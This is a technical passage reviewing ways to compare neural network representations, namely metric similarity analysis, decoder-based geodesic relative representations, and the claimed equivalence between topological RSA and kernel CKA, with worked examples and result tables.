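Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino developed metric similarity analysis (MSA) to compare two networks that receive the same inputs. At a given input, let $G$ and $G'$ be the two networks' pullback metrics. For each direction $v$, the ratio of $v^\top Gv$ to $v^\top G'v$ shows how much more the first network stretches that direction than the second, in squared length. The largest and smallest ratios are the largest and smallest solutions $\lambda$ of $Gv=\lambda G'v$. The spectral ratio distance is

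$$d_{SR}(G,G')=1-\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}}.$$

If the first network doubles lengths in one direction and keeps them in the other, while the second keeps both, the ratios are 4 and 1 and the distance is 0.5. If the second network instead doubles lengths only in the other direction, the ratios are 4 and 1/4 and the distance is 0.75. Tripling every length in either network doesn't change the distance, because it multiplies both ratios by the same number.

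MSA averages this distance over the input manifold $\mathcal M$:

$$d_{MSA}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{Vol}(\mathcal M)}\int_{\mathcal M}d_{SR}\big(G(p),G'(p)\big)\,dp.$$

In practice, the researcher compares the two layers at a grid or random sample of inputs. The layers can have different numbers of units because the size of $G$ depends only on the number of input properties. Rotating a layer's response space doesn't change the comparison, and neither does measuring an input angle in degrees instead of radians.

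Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino illustrate the method with a flat rectangle and the same rectangle rolled into a cylinder with $k$ full turns. The two surfaces have identical pullback metrics, so the MSA distance between them is zero. The Procrustes distance, after optimal rotation and rescaling, is $\sqrt{1-4/(k^2\pi^2+1)}$. This is 0.79 for one turn and 0.95 for two, and it approaches its maximum of 1 as $k$ grows.

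In the same example, a cylinder with two turns passes through itself, so inputs half the sheet's width apart evoke exactly the same response pattern. No later layer could distinguish these inputs, yet the MSA distance from the flat sheet is still zero because the pullback metric describes only what happens near each input. Direct distances between response patterns would show that the two inputs have the same response.

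MSA also ignores differences in scale, even when the scale varies from input to input. A Mercator map enlarges each small region of the globe equally in all directions, so the MSA distance between the globe and the map is zero, even though the map shows Greenland about as large as Africa. Two networks can therefore count as identical under MSA even when their manifold distances are very different.

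On a one-dimensional manifold, there is only one direction and one ratio, so the distance is always zero. MSA could not distinguish a network that spaces the years of the twentieth century evenly from one that spaces them logarithmically. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino acknowledge that the method is uninformative for curves, and note that other distances between $G$ and $G'$ can replace the spectral ratio. One of these, $\sqrt{\sum_i(\ln\lambda_i)^2}$, responds to scale but has no upper limit.

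### Rich and lazy networks

The main test used networks that solve the same task in different ways. In rich learning, the hidden layer adapts to the task, while in lazy learning it stays close to its random starting state and training mostly adjusts the output layer's weights. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 tanh units to assign points in a plane to wedge-shaped classes around a centre. Starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 produced rich learning, and a standard deviation of 10 produced lazy learning.

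Under Procrustes analysis, the rich and lazy networks were almost perfectly similar. MSA gave them a low similarity compared with the variation between networks of the same kind with different random starting weights. Most of the difference lay near the class boundaries, where the rich networks had learned to stretch the input. This stretching moves points on opposite sides of a boundary apart and concentrates the rest around the class centres.

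MSA's advantage over older methods is smaller than it first appears. When Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared networks that differed in random seed, task or learning regime, Procrustes, RSA and CKA with a nonlinear kernel all ranked the comparisons in the same order as MSA, though the size of the gaps differed. A gap that is small on one method's scale can still be reliable. For example, a rich network compared with a lazy one might score 0.98, while two networks of the same kind always score above 0.99.

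The low similarity also has more than one cause. Large starting weights push many tanh units close to −1 or 1, which warps the input at random before any training. The lazy networks kept most of this warping and differed greatly from one another, so part of the gap comes from their random starting state rather than from what the rich networks learned. The networks also trained only on points inside a disc, while most of the comparisons covered the surrounding square, about a fifth of which lies outside the training data.

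A second test compared recurrent networks with state-space models, another kind of sequence model. Both had to remember two angles, so the input manifold was a torus. Under RSA, a trained recurrent network was as similar to an untrained state-space model as to a trained one. MSA similarity reflected both architecture and training. However, MSA treated time as a third coordinate, so it used information about the dynamics that the RSA comparison lacked.

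Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note that, in practice, the researcher needs access to the network's function and must know the input manifold. For natural images, they suggest working with low-dimensional slices. They did this with ResNet18, an image classifier, using a generative model to create a continuous surface of images between three photographs. The results describe only that slice, and three other photographs could give different results.

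For brain recordings, the researcher must first fit a function to the responses, which usually requires dense sampling. The function's derivatives must also be accurate, because the error bound for MSA depends on errors in them. A fitted curve with a fine zigzag can stay close to the true curve everywhere and still be much too long. Noise easily causes such errors, so off-manifold noise remains a problem even when a fitted function replaces the graph.

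### Distances through a decoder

Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, use the pullback metric to translate between networks. They split each network into an encoder, which turns an input into a response pattern in a middle layer (the latent space), and a decoder, which turns that pattern into an output. The pullback metric measures the length of a path through the latent space by how much the output changes along it.

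MSA pulls lengths in a hidden layer back to the input manifold, using the part of the network before that layer. Yu and colleagues instead pull lengths in the output back to the latent space, using the part after the layer. Suppose two input properties $x$ and $y$ produce the hidden pattern $(x,10y)$, and the output is just $x$. In MSA, a step in $y$ is ten times as long as an equal step in $x$. In Yu and colleagues' method, the step in $y$ has length zero because it doesn't change the output.

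The difference matters for language models, where Gupta and Shenk found activation curves that bend a lot with seemingly little effect on the outputs. Lengths measured through the outputs would leave out such bending. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino consider how a layer's intrinsic geometry relates to the outputs an open question.

To compare two networks, Yu and colleagues choose a set of inputs as anchors and describe every other input by its distances to them. This list of distances is called a relative representation. Earlier versions used cosine similarity, which can change when a network rearranges its latent space in a way that its decoder compensates for. Distances measured through the decoder do not change in that case.

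Finding the shortest path to every anchor would take too long, so Yu and colleagues use the straight line through the latent space. They divide it into short steps, decode each point, and add up the distances between successive outputs. This total is never shorter than the shortest path, but it can be longer, just as a straight route over a hill can be longer than a route around it.

They tested the approximation on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. For 100 images from each data set, they compared the straight-line values with those of optimized paths. The rank correlation was 0.99 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 1.00 on CIFAR-10. Eight points along each line were enough for this agreement.

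The agreement covers only the order of the distances, so the straight lines could still be too long by varying amounts. The approximation would also look better than it is if the search settled on a path close to the one it started from. If the decoders hardly bend the latent space, straight-line distances between the decoded images might have worked as well. Yu and colleagues expect the approximation to get worse where the latent space is strongly curved, typically far from the training data.

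The straight line can also leave the representation manifold. On a folded surface, it may cross the gap between the two arms, as a shortcut edge does. A shortcut edge is short because the two patterns are close together, but a path measured through the decoder is at least as long as the distance between the two outputs. The path across the gap is therefore long if the decoder maps the two patterns to very different outputs.

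### Retrieval and stitching

In the retrieval test, the researcher takes an image's description from one network and looks for the same image among another network's descriptions. The score is the average of one divided by the correct image's rank, so it is 1 if the correct image always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For autoencoders trained from different random weights, the new descriptions gave almost perfect scores on 10,000 test images. In one timing test, the score rose from 0.35 with five anchors to 0.84 with ten and 0.998 with fifty.

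Stitching joins the encoder of one network to the decoder of another. Yu and colleagues used five anchors to match images between two autoencoders, fitted a linear map to the matches and decoded the result. The reconstructions they show are close to those of the original networks. Descriptions based on cosine similarity gave poor reconstructions.

Matching images between two autoencoders is an easy test. Both networks reconstruct the same image, so their outputs are nearly identical whatever their latent spaces look like. Anyone with both decoders could match images by comparing the reconstructions directly. The result shows that distances measured through a decoder are comparable across networks, but it provides little evidence that the latent spaces have the same geometry.

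Pretrained image models are harder to compare because they have no shared output. Yu and colleagues compared ResNet-50, two vision transformers and DINOv2, and trained a small decoder on top of each. One kind of decoder predicts the image's class, and lengths come from either its raw class scores or its class probabilities. The other kind learns to recognize each individual training image. The table gives averages over pairs of models. CUB contains photographs of birds and SVHN contains house numbers.

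| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrieval score** | | | | | |
| Cosine similarity | 0.129 | 0.166 | 0.221 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| Class scores | 0.047 | 0.112 | 0.412 | 0.280 | 0.025 |
| Class probabilities | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.211 | 0.034 |
| Individual images | 0.387 | 0.445 | 0.566 | 0.523 | 0.314 |
| **Accuracy after stitching** | | | | | |
| Cosine similarity | 90.7% | 77.5% | 54.9% | 53.1% | 38.4% |
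| Class scores | 95.5% | 87.4% | 50.1% | 59.5% | 59.0% |
| Class probabilities | 95.9% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 72.9% | 62.5% |
| Individual images | 91.5% | 77.5% | 47.9% | 55.9% | 41.6% |

The best choice of output depends on the task. Class probabilities gave the highest accuracy after stitching on every data set, but the lowest retrieval score on three of the five. A good classifier gives nearly the same output for all images of a class, which helps another network's classifier but makes individual images hard to tell apart. Distances based on class scores were worse than cosine similarity at retrieval on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and at stitching on ImageNet.

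The comparison with cosine similarity is also uneven, because the class decoders learn from labels and cosine similarity doesn't use them. The stitching test measures how well the combined network predicts those same labels, so some of the improvement may come from the labels rather than from the geometry. The method is also slower, taking about 85 to 90 seconds to compute the descriptions for CIFAR-10 with 500 anchors, compared with less than a tenth of a second for cosine similarity.

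### The claimed equivalence with CKA

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino state that topological RSA, Lin and Kriegeskorte's name for RSA with their transformed matrices, is equivalent to CKA with a radial kernel. A radial kernel is a similarity that depends only on the direct distance between two patterns. The equivalence is credited to Williams (2024), whose *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* calls RSA and CKA "largely equivalent" once RSA includes a centring step. If the equivalence also held for graph distances, researchers could skip the graph and use a standard CKA program.

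Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, sets out the argument for the topological version. Let $K_{ij}$ be the kernel's similarity between stimuli $i$ and $j$, and define a table of dissimilarities by

$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}.$$

Centring adjusts a table so that every row and column sums to zero. The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centring removes both and leaves −2 times the centred $K$. The cosine similarity between two centred tables is therefore the same whether the researcher starts from $D$ or $K$.

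With the Gaussian kernel $K_{ij}=\exp(-d_{ij}^2/\ell)$, the dissimilarity becomes $D_{ij}=2-2\exp(-d_{ij}^2/\ell)$. For $\ell=1$, direct distances of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 give dissimilarities of 0, 0.44, 1.26, 1.96 and 2.00. The dissimilarity levels off at large distances, much as it does in an RGTM. Williams concludes that nonlinear CKA is equivalent to "a form of topological RSA with centering", a narrower claim than that of Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino.

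The Gaussian curve differs from Lin and Kriegeskorte's transform, and a lower threshold above zero can make it impossible for any kernel to match the transform exactly. A valid kernel assigns each stimulus a point in some space, and $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between the points for stimuli $i$ and $j$. If A and B are at distance zero and so are B and C, all three share one point, so A and C must be at distance zero too. In the L-shaped example with $l=1$ and $u=1.5$, the RGTM entries are 0 for A and B and for B and C, but 1 for A and C, so no kernel can produce them.

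Centring can also change the comparison considerably. If three stimuli lie on a line at −1, 1 and 0 in one system and at 1, 1 and −2 in another, their squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. The cosine similarity between the two sets of distances is 1/3 without centring and 0 with it, while their ordinary correlation is −1. Williams uses a similar case to argue that uncentred scores can be too high, but leaves open whether RSA should always include centring. The argument does not cover rank correlations, which many RSA studies use.

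The equivalence does not extend to the RGDM. A radial kernel depends only on the straight-line distance between two points, so it gives two dots one centimetre apart on the rolled sheet of paper the same value whether they lie on the same turn or on neighbouring turns. Graph distances are meant to capture this difference. They also depend on the other stimuli. Removing B from the L made the graph distance from A to E infinite, but any radial kernel would give this pair the same value with or without B.

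A researcher could still centre two RGDMs and compute their cosine similarity if all the entries are finite, since the algebra works for any symmetric table. But the result would not be CKA with a radial kernel, and the table might not correspond to any valid kernel. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) describes using nearest-neighbour structure as a natural extension of CKA. A kernel computed from a neighbour graph would resemble the RGDM more closely than a radial kernel does, since its entries can depend on stimuli that lie between the two being compared.

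### From wide kernels to narrow ones

The kernel's width acts much like the upper threshold. Alvarez proves that CKA with a Gaussian kernel approaches linear CKA as the kernel widens, so a very wide kernel adds almost nothing. Similarly, when $l$ is zero, setting the upper threshold at the largest distance leaves the RDM's shape unchanged.

In the opposite limit, with a very narrow kernel and dense sampling, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino show that the score depends only on the two networks' pullback metrics. Before normalization, it is proportional to

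$$\int_{\mathcal M}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det\left(\tfrac12(G+G')\right)}}\,dp.$$

This brings CKA close to MSA, but the two measures are sensitive to different changes. Suppose one network leaves a flat sheet unchanged, a second doubles the sheet's length and halves its width, and a third doubles both. In the narrow limit, the second and third networks both have a CKA similarity of 0.8 to the first, while their MSA similarities to it are 0.25 and 1, respectively.

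Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino regard the CKA result as paradoxical, because the third network only enlarges the sheet. The paradox depends partly on using the same kernel width for every network. If the researcher sets the width in proportion to each network's typical distance, uniform enlargement no longer affects the score, and the third network scores 1.

CKA measures similarity rather than distance, but *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes that the arccosine of CKA satisfies the requirements of a distance. Researchers can therefore map many networks by their CKA scores, as they can with MSA.

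### What each method needs and ignores

| Method | Needs | Ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RGDM | a table of direct distances among densely spaced stimuli | bends in the manifold, if the sampling is dense enough |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | response patterns to the same stimuli | differences among large distances, and paths through other stimuli |
| MSA | both networks up to the chosen layer, and a known input manifold with at least two dimensions | local scale, and collisions between distant inputs |
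| Relative geodesic representations | a decoder for each network, and shared anchors | differences between patterns that do not affect the output |

Only the first two methods work directly on brain recordings. For artificial networks, MSA tests whether two networks stretch a controlled set of inputs in the same directions, while distances through a decoder measure differences that affect a particular output. Neither gives a table of manifold distances between stimuli. Computing one would require finding the shortest paths under the pullback metric.

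A graph can also be combined with the network's function. Yu and colleagues suggest building a nearest-neighbour graph in the latent space to keep paths close to the data. The researcher could then weight each edge by the change in the decoder's output along it. A shortcut between two patterns with very different outputs would get a large weight, so shortest paths would tend to avoid it, but a shortcut between patterns with similar outputs would still have a small weight.
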